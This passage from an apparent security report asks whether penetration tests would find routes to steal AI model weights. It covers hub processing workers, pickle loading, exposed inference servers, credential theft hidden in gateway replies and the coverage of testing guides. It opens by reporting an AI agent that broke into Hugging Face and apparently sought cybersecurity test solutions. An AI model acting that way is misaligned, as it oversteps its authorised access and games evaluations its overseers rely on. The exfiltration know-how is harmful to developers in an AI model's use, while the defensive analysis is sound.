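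A fuller account followed on 27 July. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, which appeared to contain problems and solutions from cybersecurity tests. The intruder also read some operational records of search queries.

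The finding about public models concerns tampering, whereas the danger to private weights is copying. The later account is more reassuring about copying because it lists no customer models among the content accessed. But Hugging Face believes the intruder wanted the test solutions, so its leaving private models alone is weak evidence that it couldn't have read them. The fourth condition depends on whether the stolen credentials would have given access to private repositories, and neither account settles this.

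### Would a web application test have found it?

A test based on OWASP's web guide, a natural choice for a website like Hugging Face, would only partly have met the first condition. Testers would certainly have listed the site's pages and upload functions, but the vulnerable software ran on a backend worker, and only a tester who followed an uploaded dataset through the system would have found it.

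The test would also have partly met the second condition. One weakness was template injection, in which software executes a user's text as part of a template. This is a well-known web flaw, and OWASP's guide has a test for it. Testers usually try it on forms and web addresses, but here the text was in a dataset's configuration. The other weakness was in how the dataset was loaded. According to the later summary, it exposed files on the worker, including secrets. Finding it would have required some knowledge of dataset formats.

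A web test would have met the third condition, because a tester who ran code on a company's production machine would report it as critical with or without a CVE. It would most likely have fallen short on the fourth, because continuing from the worker into the cluster would normally need wider permission. An internal test that started on a worker, with the client's agreement, would have better shown which credentials and repositories an intruder could reach from there.

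Hugging Face does not say in its disclosure what earlier penetration tests had covered, so the intrusion doesn't prove that a test failed. The company may have commissioned tests that left out the processing system, tests that included it but missed the weaknesses, or no tests at all.

### A developer that downloads from a hub

Leading developers train their main models themselves, but their researchers still download smaller models and datasets for comparison and experiments. A network scan won't reveal these downloads, so the tester has to ask researchers which outside files they use and search the company's code for places that load them, which may include notebooks, training jobs and evaluation scripts.

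General testers know the underlying weakness, which is the unsafe loading of untrusted data. As Qin and colleagues note, OWASP treats it as a serious risk, and it has an entry, CWE-502, in the public list of weakness types. That entry describes a kind of mistake, rather than a flaw in a particular product as a CVE does, so a tester can cite it when reporting a script that will open any pickle file. The tester should also check whether the script permits remote code, which framework version it uses, and whether the company keeps its own copies of approved models.

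The most important check is what the account that loads a model file can access. Formats and scanners sometimes fail, so a cautious developer has to assume that a malicious file will eventually run. The client's engineers can supply a harmless model file that records which machine and account opened it, and the tester can look up that account's permissions. If the file opened on an isolated machine with no stored credentials and no route to the internet, the exposure is small. If it opened in a notebook whose account can read the checkpoint store, one malicious download could let an attacker steal the company's unreleased model. The check is worth repeating for internal files, because IBM's red team relied on the same weakness when it replaced models in clients' own registries.

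### A hub as a store of private weights

A developer that keeps private models on a hub can test its own account there. The tester lists every member of the account, collects the access tokens that people and programs use, and checks which private models each token can open. Such a test would have shown the owner of the leaked token found by Wiz how much access it gave. The tester should also check whether former employees' tokens still work and whether anyone would notice a large download.

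A hub with many thousands of customers is unlikely to let each of them run penetration tests against its processing workers or internal clusters. A customer can ask for a summary of the hub's own tests and check whether the testers uploaded hostile files, continued from a worker into the clusters, and tried to read private repositories. If the hub won't provide this information, the customer has to decide whether to store a model there at all. For an unreleased frontier model, the hub's convenience doesn't seem to justify a risk that the customer can't measure.

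For downloaded files, the general methods are weakest on the first condition, because a tester may never learn that the company brings in outside files. For private weights stored on a hub, the methods work well for testing the customer's access tokens but hardly at all for testing the hub's internal systems.

| Condition | Developer that downloads from a hub | Private weights stored on a hub |
|---|---|---|
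| Leads the tester to the component | Rarely: scans list machines, and the hub belongs to another company | Partly: PTES would lead to the account if staff mention it, but not to the hub's internal systems |
| Supplies a procedure that reveals the exposure | Partly: testers know unsafe loading from web applications but have no procedure for finding where models load | Partly: ordinary access checks work for tokens and members, while only the hub can test its own systems |
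| Counts as a finding without a CVE | Yes on paper, though a firm that relies on scanner output would miss loading that is unsafe by design | Yes, for tokens with too much access and for flaws in the hub's own software |
| Followed through to the weights | Only if the tester goes on to check what the loading account can read | Yes for a token, if the tester lists the models it opens; unknown for the hub's systems unless the hub shares its test results |

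## Inference servers

A company can keep outsiders away from its training cluster and checkpoint store, but its inference servers take requests from paying customers. These requests usually pass through a gateway that checks the customer's account, then reach the program that runs the model. Other copies of the model often run on internal servers, where researchers evaluate it before release and staff use it in their own work. A penetration test of the public service may not cover those copies.

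### What the server holds

An inference server holds unencrypted weights in GPU memory and often keeps a second copy on its local disk, so that the program can restart without fetching them again. It also has credentials for the registry or store that supplies its models. If a model is too large for one machine, each machine holds only part of it in memory, but its disk or credentials may still give access to all the weights.

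Many serving programs have administrative functions for loading and removing models, in addition to the interface that answers requests. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes these functions in Ollama, which people use to run models on their own hardware. Some show which models are available, and others download, upload, create, copy and delete them. The upload function sends a model's weights to a registry elsewhere, so it can be used to publish a model, but an attacker could also use it to steal one.

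Someone can also imitate a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The new model behaves somewhat like the original. The imitator may use the interface exactly as a paying customer would, so a penetration test would reveal little about imitation, and a developer would look for it in usage records. Imitation falls outside the four conditions because they concern the weight file itself.

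### How many servers are open to the internet

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 software products for running or working with language models. They identified each product by signs such as its default port or web page title. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. Nearly half were Ollama servers, and only 6,077 ran vLLM, which is built for heavier traffic. The total also includes chat interfaces and 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, so not all of the services are inference servers.

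The researchers then sent unauthenticated requests to a sample of servers for most of the products. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 responded (80 per cent), compared with 53 of 379 Jupyter servers (14 per cent) and 10 of 362 vLLM servers (2.8 per cent). Ollama's upload function responded on 54 per cent of the sampled Ollama servers. This doesn't prove that anyone could have copied a model from those servers, because the researchers sent only harmless requests and didn't attempt a transfer.

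The low figure for vLLM is hard to interpret because a default vLLM installation has no authentication either, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Perhaps operators who expose vLLM usually add some protection, or many of the machines FOFA listed were not running its interface.

The Ollama total is almost certainly too high as a count of servers running at one time. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole IPv4 address space for Ollama daily for a year from February 2025 and never found more than 16,821 servers on one day. FOFA's index probably keeps entries for servers that are no longer online and counts some machines many times. Hou and colleagues themselves found 6,206 services under a single domain name that ran on two addresses. Other published counts also vary. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* gives 175,000 hosts over 293 days, and Cyera's *Bleeding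 Llama* (2026) gives about 300,000.

| Source | What it counts | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in a search engine, April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses that answered on the busiest day | 16,821 |
| Xu and colleagues | Different addresses that answered during a year | 152,137 |
| SentinelOne | Hosts seen over 293 days | 175,000, with a persistent core of 23,000 |
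| Elzer and colleagues | Entries in Shodan, another search engine | Nearly 20,000 |
| Cyera | Servers described as exposed in May 2026 | About 300,000 |

Xu and colleagues also checked how often operators fixed known flaws. For five CVEs, between 0.43 and 2.9 per cent of the addresses running a vulnerable version later ran a fixed one. These figures understate the repairs, because half of all addresses appeared on no more than five days, and an operator who set up a new server at a new address wouldn't count. Still, they suggest that many people install this software and don't update it.

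Self-hosted servers are a poor sample of the servers that frontier developers use. Ollama is mostly a tool for running models that anyone can download, so its servers usually hold nothing secret to steal, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results even to vLLM. A frontier developer probably serves its main models with software its own engineers wrote or heavily modified. The surveys are better evidence of what happens when people accept the default settings. A researcher at a frontier company who starts one of these programs to test an unreleased model gets the same defaults, on an internal network that internet surveys cannot reach.

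### What attackers send to them

Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a decoy system that imitates 14 services on one machine. Nine are programs that people host themselves, including Ollama, vLLM, Jupyter and MLflow, and the other five are cloud interfaces such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. InferD replies only with prepared answers and never runs anything an attacker sends. A firewall rule also stops it from opening connections to other machines, so an attacker can't use it to reach them.

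InferD ran for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of this traffic was reconnaissance. About 71 per cent of the addresses sent only one request, and 64 per cent of the requests were only for the front page or the list of models.

More seriously, three addresses sent 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many model providers and stores the keys for them. Each request carried a program for collecting credentials, including keys for AI and cloud services, secrets stored on the machine, and anything the machine's cloud identity could retrieve from password stores. A second version, which could also search Kubernetes, appeared three days after the first, so somebody was still developing the program.

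The program was designed to return the stolen credentials inside the gateway's ordinary reply, so a company that watched only for unusual outgoing connections would not have noticed the theft. Keys are short enough to hide this way. A terabyte of weights would be much harder to hide, but one of the stolen keys might give access to the store where the weights are kept.

Hammouchi and Lenzini treat the deployment as a check that InferD works, and don't draw conclusions about attackers in general from a single server. Nobody used the credentials they planted, but this means little because the credentials weren't anywhere that thieves look. A skilled attacker can also recognise InferD by asking it a question that takes some reasoning to answer. A decoy on the internet can't show what intruders do once they are inside a company.

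Elzer and colleagues ran a decoy that imitates only Ollama, with four copies on a cloud service and a university network. Over 84 days from the end of June 2026, it recorded 290,887 interactions. Most were again automated searches for servers and models, but some visitors tried to misuse the model-management functions, run their own code or mine cryptocurrency. Because the decoy advertised well-known public models such as Llama and Mistral, it can't show how many of these visitors would have copied a private one.

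### Three sets of credentials in one workload

Microsoft's *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on a real inference workload from the records of the company's managed Kubernetes service. A malicious software package arrived in an inference pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit), and credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later. The attacker exploited no CVE and did not need to escape the container.

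According to Sharma and Sedai, one such pod can hold three sets of credentials:

- tokens for other programs in the same cluster;
- credentials for the systems that build and deploy software, including model repositories;
- a cloud identity that gives access to Azure's management functions.

The second set is the most direct route to weights, because a model repository may hold many models besides the one the pod is serving. Sharma and Sedai also report that GPU machines commonly run containers with high privileges because the hardware requires it. An attacker who takes over such a container can therefore often take over the machine, even if the company has patched every known container escape.

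The theft would have been hard to spot. Inference software routinely installs packages while it runs, so security teams have learned to ignore these installations. A pod also has legitimate reasons to request its cloud credentials, and Sharma and Sedai found that an attacker's request to the credential service looks the same as a legitimate one.

Microsoft sells a product that detects attacks of this kind, and Sharma and Sedai don't say how many clusters they examined or whether anyone took a model. They list what a pod can hold, but a careful developer's pods may hold less. As on a shared GPU host, a tester can check by starting with client-supplied access to one inference pod and looking up what each of its credentials can read. A server that runs one model needs to read only that model's file. If its account can read the whole registry, a flaw in the public chatbot also exposes the company's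 unreleased models.

### What a test of the interface can find

Some flaws in serving software are visible to anyone who reads the documentation and sends a few requests. In May 2024 Oligo Security reported six flaws to Ollama's maintainers, who accepted four and disputed two. One of the disputed flaws, described in Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs*, let anyone who could reach an Ollama server make it upload its stored models to a machine of their choice, because the upload function required no login.

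Ollama's maintainers replied that operators should use a proxy or similar filter to control which functions outsiders can reach. Ray's developers had likewise left network security to operators. Oligo objected that Ollama handles ordinary requests and model management on the same network port, and that its documentation didn't tell operators to separate them. NVIDIA's Triton inference server and TorchServe use different ports for the two, so an operator can block one port and leave the other open.

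This flaw exposes model weights more plainly than any other serving-software flaw described here, because the affected function exists to transfer them. Oligo says that many Ollama users run private models, though it gives no figure. The disputed weakness had no CVE when Oligo published it in October 2024, so a scanner could have missed it, as with Ray. Elzer and colleagues cite a later entry, CVE-2025-63389, for Ollama's lack of authentication. With the client's permission, a tester can check for the weakness without a CVE entry by putting a dummy model on the server and uploading it to a registry that the client controls.

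vLLM has a subtler problem. An operator can require callers to present a key, but vLLM's security documentation warns that the key protects only some of the functions on the server. A caller without one can still get answers from the model by another route, or pause the server altogether. None of the functions it lists uploads the weights. There is, however, a development mode that lets a caller run arbitrary methods on the engine, and the documentation tells operators never to turn it on in production.

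To find the gap, a tester has to list every function on the server and try each one without a key. A tester who tried only the main function and saw the server reject the request would report that authentication works. Testing every function is ordinary work under OWASP's web guide and takes patience but no knowledge of machine learning.

### What takes a review of the source code

Other flaws stay hidden until someone studies the code. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (August 2025) describes a chain of three vulnerabilities. An error message revealed the private name of a memory area that parts of the program use to communicate, and another function did not check whether callers were allowed to use the memory area they named. An outsider without a login could combine these mistakes to interfere with the server's internal memory and potentially take control of the server.

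Wiz found the chain of vulnerabilities by auditing the component that runs models written in Python. Wiz lists model theft as a possible result but doesn't report copying a model. An attacker who controls the server should be able to copy the weights, since the server has to read them to run the model. NVIDIA released a fix less than three months after Wiz's report, and from then on a scanner could identify a vulnerable server by its version number.

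More Triton flaws became public soon afterwards. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one from the Pwn2Own hacking contest that also required no login. GCVE (2025) lists another in the functions that control which models the server runs. A developer that fixed only the three flaws Wiz reported would still have been vulnerable.

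A vLLM flaw from February 2026 is closer to what a company with paying customers faces. On servers running models that accept video, an attacker could run code just by sending a link to a malicious video, which exploited a bug in the video-decoding software. According to GitLab's entry, the attack was feasible even on servers that required a key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because it leads to full compromise of the system without a login. A gateway that checks customers' accounts would not stop a customer from sending such a link.

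This attack, like the one on Triton, began with an error message that revealed details of the server's memory. A web tester might well notice such a message, since testers routinely look for revealing errors, but would usually report it as a minor problem. Only someone who knew the code could recognize it as the first step towards control of the server.

In 2026 researchers reported two similar flaws in Ollama. When a user uploaded a model file and asked Ollama to compress it, the program used the size stated in the file without checking it against the data. It could then copy neighbouring memory into the new model, which the attacker could retrieve with the same upload function that Oligo had complained about. Cyera lists prompts, conversations and stored keys among the data that might leak. The upload function already exposed the weights on an open server, so the new danger is to the other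 systems that those keys give access to.

GCVE (2026) lists version 0.17.1 as the first safe release for the flaw Cyera found. CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) reports that the other flaw had no patch when the centre published it in April, and that the centre had been unable to reach Ollama's maintainers. A scanner could have reported this second flaw, but the operator would have had no patched version to install. The remaining protection was to restrict who could upload models, and a tester can check whether that restriction is in place.

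Cyera also states that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. Xu and colleagues found that this is true of the standard container setup, while an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A tester therefore has to check how each copy was installed.

Few penetration tests allow enough time for this kind of code review, and for popular open-source servers a company can rely partly on outside researchers to do it. Outside researchers cannot audit serving software that a frontier developer wrote for its own use, so the developer has to commission the review, even if a test of the interface finds nothing. Such reviews may be getting cheaper, since the researcher who reported the unpatched Ollama flaw found it with the help of AI.

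### What only an internal test can find

When a model runs on several machines, the machines exchange messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a weakness in this messaging that appeared in software from Meta, NVIDIA, Modular and others. The programs accepted messages without authentication and deserialized them with pickle, so a malicious message could run code. Oligo found the weakness by reading source code, and also found that developers had copied the faulty code from one project to the next. One file in SGLang, a popular inference server, began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

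In vLLM, the secondary machines opened whatever the primary machine sent them. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30165* describes the flaw as an escalation point, meaning that an intruder who controlled the primary machine could use it to take over the others. Each machine may have only part of the model in memory, so an intruder who had reached the primary machine through a customer's request could use the flaw to collect the rest of the weights.

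vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the flaw. According to their advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, it affected only an older engine that was already off by default, and only when a model was split across several machines. The maintainers didn't expect that setup to be common, and advised anyone using it to keep it on a secure network. It may be uncommon among vLLM's users as a whole, but a developer whose model doesn't fit on one machine has to split it somehow. Oligo counts the vLLM flaw as fixed because the newer engine is safe. It also reports incomplete repairs in SGLang and none in Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve, and says such known problems can persist without a CVE.

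A tester who sends requests as a customer can't reach this messaging in a properly built service. Oligo found thousands of such channels open to the internet, which an external port scan would reveal. To test the rest, the tester needs client-supplied access to one inference server and has to try connecting to its neighbours from there. The tester should also try from an ordinary staff laptop. vLLM's documentation warns that one of its dependencies listens on every network interface by default, even when the model runs on a single machine. Source review can identify an unsafe channel, but an internal test is needed to find out who can reach it in a particular company.

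### How an inference server fares on the four conditions

Inference servers do best on the first condition, at least when they serve the public, because any test of the company's main product will include the request interface. The copies that researchers run for evaluation are easier to miss, because they may exist for only a few days and not appear in any inventory. Checking the registry for accounts that have recently downloaded a model would be a better way to find them than scanning the network.

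The second condition is partly met. OWASP's guide explains how to find functions that lack a login, and a scanner finds published flaws in products it recognises. Neither directs a tester to examine the messaging between machines, and even extensive testing from outside will not reliably reveal an unknown flaw of the kind Wiz found in Triton.

An upload function without a login is a finding under any of the general methods, so they meet the third condition. The report may still understate its severity. A tester may regard an internal Ollama server as a harmless experiment, and the client can dispute the finding by citing the maintainers' position that the operator should have filtered the function.

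On the fourth condition, an intruder who controls the server can easily reach the weights it is running, and a tester can show that the intruder could read them by recording the serving program's permissions in the report. A tester following the general methods is less likely to find the other models that the server's credentials can open. PTES comes closest, since it has testers work outwards from each machine they compromise. If the contract covers only the public interface, the tester has to stop at the server, and the client won't learn whether its chatbot's credentials also open the registry of unreleased models.

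## Assessment methods written for machine learning since 2023

Security firms, standards bodies and volunteers have published many guides to assessing AI systems since 2023. Some cover testing a model's behaviour, some cover testing the infrastructure it runs on, and others list controls that a company must have. Only infrastructure testers try to do what a thief would do, but most of the guides are about behaviour or controls.

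### Early frameworks and top-ten lists

In June 2023 the chip maker NVIDIA described its AI red team, which combined data scientists with specialists in breaking into systems. The team's framework covered technical flaws in both the infrastructure and the model, from the first idea for a model to its retirement. The framework organised the work, but a tester would still have needed a procedure for examining a component such as a checkpoint store. Security firms soon began selling assessments of AI systems, and both IBM and CrowdStrike offered them by the end of 2024.

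Many of the publications that followed, such as the World Digital Technology Academy's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024), were about applications built on language models. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that the usual test suites fail for AI because security firms developed them for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. That is a good reason to test a chatbot differently, since a hostile prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth. It has little bearing on weight theft, because a tester who checks twice whether an account has permission to read a checkpoint will get the same answer.

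OWASP's top-ten list of risks for language-model applications is probably the most widely read of these. The 2023–24 edition had an entry for model theft, *LLM10*. Its first example was an attacker who exploits a misconfigured network or application to get into a company's model repository, and its second was a disgruntled employee who leaks the model. The third example involved imitating a model by querying it.

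OWASP's top ten security risks for LLM applications no longer include model theft. OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition on 2 September, and the ten risks given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* start with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Supply chain risks are also on the list. Leaving out model theft is defensible, because most companies that build such applications rent access to somebody else's model and have no weights to lose. But a frontier developer does have weights to lose, and if it used the list to plan its tests, it would find no reminder to test for model theft.

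### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE programme, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary intrusion techniques. Both group techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as finding credentials or getting data out. ATLAS also has case studies of real incidents and research exercises, including the first ShadowRay campaign.

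ATLAS has entries for finding and collecting a victim's models, so a tester who planned an engagement from it would at least know to look for weights. It also distinguishes copying a model through its query interface from stealing it by ordinary intrusion. For ordinary intrusion, MITRE refers the reader to ATT&CK, which describes many ways to move data out of a network but doesn't specifically cover checkpoint stores or model registries.

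ATLAS is also a catalogue of attacks, not a testing methodology. A tester can learn from it that intruders search for models, but not how to check whether a particular company's models are readable. MITRE is still expanding it, and made a large batch of additions about AI agents in late 2025.

### A method organised by the model's life

Jules Bader's *AI System Intrusion Methodology* is much closer to a working method for infrastructure. Bader, a penetration tester at the French branch of the consultancy CGI, writes that machine learning can seem very opaque to most people in that job. The method follows a model from the collection of training data, through training, to the distribution and use of the finished files. For each stage, Bader lists typical targets and techniques and describes a sample engagement.

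In the data-collection stage, the targets include upload forms, message queues, processing scripts and the storage that raw data passes through. Web testers already know many of the weaknesses, such as unsafe parsing of malicious files. In the sample engagement, the tester exploits a flaw in a file import and obtains information about the cloud identity of the machine that processes the file. This could put model weights at risk, because the same identity might also have permission to read model storage.

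For the training stage, Bader lists the training code, its configuration files and secrets, research notebooks, and experiment-tracking servers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases. IBM's red team found routes to clients' models in much the same places. But Bader's main aim at this stage is to alter training so that the finished model has a hidden backdoor. In the sample engagement, the tester starts with a data scientist's compromised account at a social network and changes how a model learns to detect disinformation, so that it ignores one campaign.

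Planting a backdoor is a serious result, and arguably harder to achieve than theft. But because this stage aims for a backdoor, a tester could follow it faithfully, gain control of an account that can read the model, and never check whether the account can download it. Bader's training-stage targets also omit the cluster's scheduler and management controllers. A general tester using the method would still examine notebooks and experiment servers, which the older standards do not name. Adding one question about readable weights would make the method considerably more useful against theft.

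### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November, after Marco Morana and Matteo Meucci wrote a first draft earlier that year. OWASP presents the guide as the first open, community-driven standard for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. Trustworthiness covers security as well as bias, invented facts and declining model performance over time. OWASP intends the guide for software developers, architects, data analysts, researchers, auditors and risk officers, and doesn't list penetration testers among them.

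The guide has 32 tests, according to the file list in OWASP's public repository. Fourteen concern the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. The infrastructure tests are:

- supply chain tampering;
- resource exhaustion;
- plugin boundary violations;
- capability misuse;
- fine-tuning poisoning;
- development-time model theft.

Some of these tests involve infrastructure only loosely. The developer mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, which condenses the guide into instructions for AI agents, describes the test for capability misuse as an attempt to make the AI system use its own file access, network access or code execution in ways its owner didn't intend. The test for resource exhaustion involves overloading a service with requests that need a lot of computation. Neither test would normally lead a tester to a GPU cluster.

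The test for supply chain tampering is more relevant because it covers files from model hubs. The tester verifies each model file's checksum or signature, scans the file for malicious code and looks for outdated dependencies. This fills a gap, since general methods rarely have testers check downloaded models. But the test can end once the tester knows whether a file is malicious. For weight theft, the read access of the account that opens the file matters more, because a scanner will eventually miss a malicious file.

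### The test for theft of models under development

Only the last of the six is directly about stealing stored weights. According to mastepanoski's summary, its objective is to determine whether someone could take models, weights or proprietary training artefacts during development, training or deployment. The tester does five things:

1. audits the access controls on model storage and registries;
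2. checks whether unauthorised downloads are possible;
3. evaluates encryption of models in storage and in transit;
4. tests the security of the automated pipelines that build and deliver models;
5. assesses which developers have access to production models.

A summary of the OWASP test lists four signs of a problem: insufficient access controls on model files, models stored without encryption, overly permissive developer access, and missing records of who accessed a model. The summary is a paraphrase and not entirely reliable (it gives the number of tests as 44 but lists 32), so it is a better guide to the test's outline than to OWASP's exact procedure.

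Parts of this test might have missed the weaknesses that IBM's red team used to copy a model from SageMaker with leaked read-only keys. An attempt at an unauthorised download might have shown nothing, because the keys belonged to an account with permission to read the files, and a tester could have found the files encrypted and recorded a pass. An audit of the storage would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the account could read every model, which a tester could report as overly permissive. If the company had kept Amazon's default settings, the tester would also have found that reads of individual files were not logged.

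OWASP's test improves on the general methods because it can treat an account's access as a finding even when the account has exactly the access its owner was meant to have. The general methods offer little help in that case. The summary gives no threshold for excessive access, but RAND's experts couldn't agree on one either.

The test is weaker on the systems around the storage. A company could have a well-run registry, encrypted checkpoints and good logs, but also a Ray cluster without a password. A tester who examined only storage, registries and delivery pipelines would rate the company's security highly, yet an intruder could submit a job to the cluster and use the job's legitimate permissions to read the checkpoints. The tester would also miss credentials in notebooks and inference servers unless they looked for them while auditing who has access.

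People who use the guide may also skip the test. One user, Mastepanoski, gives it the lowest of three priorities and leaves it out of the tests suggested for chatbots, classifiers, agents and systems that retrieve documents. Mastepanoski's suggested schedule for testing an AI agent allows 10 to 15 minutes for all the infrastructure tests together. These choices are Mastepanoski's, not OWASP's. They make sense for a company testing a product built on a rented model, which is probably the most common use of the guide, but a frontier developer would have to reverse the priorities.

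### Threats and tests in the AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate online reference on AI security, covers the threat of model theft well. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* defines direct runtime model theft as breaking into a live system to steal the model's parameters, for example from memory or storage. OWASP distinguishes this from copying a model through normal use and from a leak out of the development environment. A thief can use a stolen copy to search for inputs that defeat the original model, without facing the developer's rate limits or detection systems. OWASP counts model parameters among the sensitive information that a company's development infrastructure has to protect.

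The Exchange has much less on how to test for theft. OWASP divides security testing of an AI system into conventional penetration testing, validation of the model's performance, and AI security testing, and its testing page covers only the last. The Exchange gives a nine-step procedure for testing for prompt injection, from collecting hostile inputs to rerunning the test before each deployment, but no equivalent for theft of a model from storage. Its list of threats to test for includes theft of a model's parameters or functionality under predictive systems, such as fraud detection, but not under generative ones.

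The page does have a detailed test for vector stores, databases that represent passages of text as lists of numbers. Some AI systems look up documents in these databases before answering. OWASP has the tester query the database directly with different users' credentials, bypassing the model, and confirm that each user can retrieve only what the original documents' permissions allow. The tester also tries to reconstruct the source text using read access to the database, as if a password had leaked.

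With a few changes, this would provide most of a procedure for testing a checkpoint store. The tester would try to access the storage directly with each type of account, then assume that one credential had leaked and check which models it exposed. So the missing procedure doesn't look hard to write. OWASP seems to have left it out because of how it separated AI testing from conventional testing.

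### Do the guides defer to each other?

General guides don't name machine-learning systems, and AI guides leave conventional testing to the general guides. Some machine-learning systems could therefore have no specific procedure in either, even though there was good reason, when each guide was written, to think the other kind covered them.

The claim about general guides is largely true, but a guide can cover a system without naming it. The general guides mainly lack procedures for features specific to machine learning systems, such as jobs that run with another user's privileges, or messages that inference servers accept from each other without authentication.

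The claim about AI guides holds for the testing page of the AI Exchange and, in effect, for the theft entry in ATLAS. It also holds for OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of testable requirements from data collection to a system's retirement. The standard's *Preface* limits it to controls for risks specific to AI, "rather than general application security", and states that it doesn't replace existing standards. The claim doesn't hold for the AI Testing Guide, which has a test for model theft, or for Bader's method, which includes a good deal of conventional intrusion.

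Model storage and registries therefore have a specific procedure, though a brief one. The gap remains for schedulers, management controllers, communication between inference servers, and the credentials stored on notebooks and inference servers. For these, a tester has to rely on product documentation, research such as IBM's, or a general method applied with some knowledge of how the systems work.

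The guides were not meant to be used alone. OWASP recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional application testing because "an integrated view is more effective than either alone". In its example, a red team might use prompts to manipulate an AI agent that has access to tools through a server, but the server may also have ordinary web flaws that a conventional tester would find. The combination could work well for model weights. A tester would look at the registry as part of OWASP's model theft test, then use PTES to follow any access and see what could leave the company.

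Combining the guides requires someone who has read both and controls the scope of both tests. Suppose a developer hires an AI red team to test its chatbot and a conventional firm to test its office network and production website. The red team follows the AI Exchange and leaves out conventional intrusion. The conventional firm stays within its contract, which doesn't mention the research environment. Both reports could be accurate and thorough even though nobody tested the checkpoint store.

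OWASP offers a partial remedy for this. It says that testers of agents should decide in advance which layers they will cover and report any untested threat categories as findings. For systems that retrieve documents, an untested route for incoming data also counts as a finding. If the developer in the example had applied the same rule to both contracts, each report would have had to list the research environment as untested, and someone comparing the two would have noticed the gap. OWASP gives this rule only for agents and document retrieval, but it doesn't depend on those technologies.

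### Turning required controls into tests

Lists of required controls can also fill some of the gap. A tester can pick a requirement and try to show that the company doesn't meet it, which is often easier than inventing a test from scratch.

*Deploy*, part of RAND's online guide to securing AI, has 19 controls for model weights. One is to keep weights on secure servers and off local devices, so a tester could search researchers' laptops for weight files. Another is to segment the systems that process weights, which a tester could check by trying to reach them from an ordinary office computer. RAND also recommends a central inventory of production models. A tester could compare that inventory with what is in storage, which might reveal forgotten copies, though a company could leave unfinished checkpoints out of the inventory because they aren't in production.

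In this list, RAND asks for regular vulnerability scans of the systems that manage weights, but not for a penetration test. In the corresponding list for development in its guide, RAND does ask for simulated attacks, but under the heading of adversarial robustness, which concerns how the model handles hostile inputs. A company could therefore follow both lists without ever simulating an attack on its weight servers. By contrast, the SL3 benchmark in RAND's earlier report on model weights includes penetration testing.

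AISVS is easier to turn into tests because OWASP wrote its requirements to be verified by testing, inspection or audit, though testers still have to work out the attacks themselves. LRQA's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* describes 12 chapters, including ones on infrastructure, access control and the model supply chain, and 191 requirements in the accompanying research wiki. LRQA sells assurance services, so it has an interest in companies adopting such standards.

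The UK has a voluntary code for AI security. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the government, explains the code. The code sets baseline protections for many kinds of AI system, and the government intended it as the basis for a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI. A developer could use the code to define what a test should verify, but would still need a testing methodology.

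NIST's work may turn out to be the most useful for testers because it builds on controls that already have assessment procedures. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays that would adapt SP 800-53, its main catalogue of controls, to five situations. Four cover the use of generative models, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents, and the fifth is for AI developers. A companion guide, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing mechanisms. An overlay for developers could therefore reuse these procedures. NIST would still have to adapt them, since a procedure for checking access to "the system" doesn't include trying a training job's account on another project's checkpoints.

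NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It describes outcomes an organisation should achieve, so it is better suited to setting priorities than to planning a test.

### What the SL5 draft asks testers to do

The draft SL5 standard is another overlay on SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Version 0.1, from March 2026, draws on ten of NIST's twenty control families. It omits the assessment family, which includes NIST's control for penetration testing.

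That has limited significance because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, custom hardware and staff vetting, and a company can arrange a penetration test in months. The overlay adds to NIST's base requirements without replacing them. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, a US defence baseline that incorporates FedRAMP's requirements for high-risk systems. FedRAMP already requires penetration tests. An online edition updated on 4 June 2026 has 43 controls, still in ten families.

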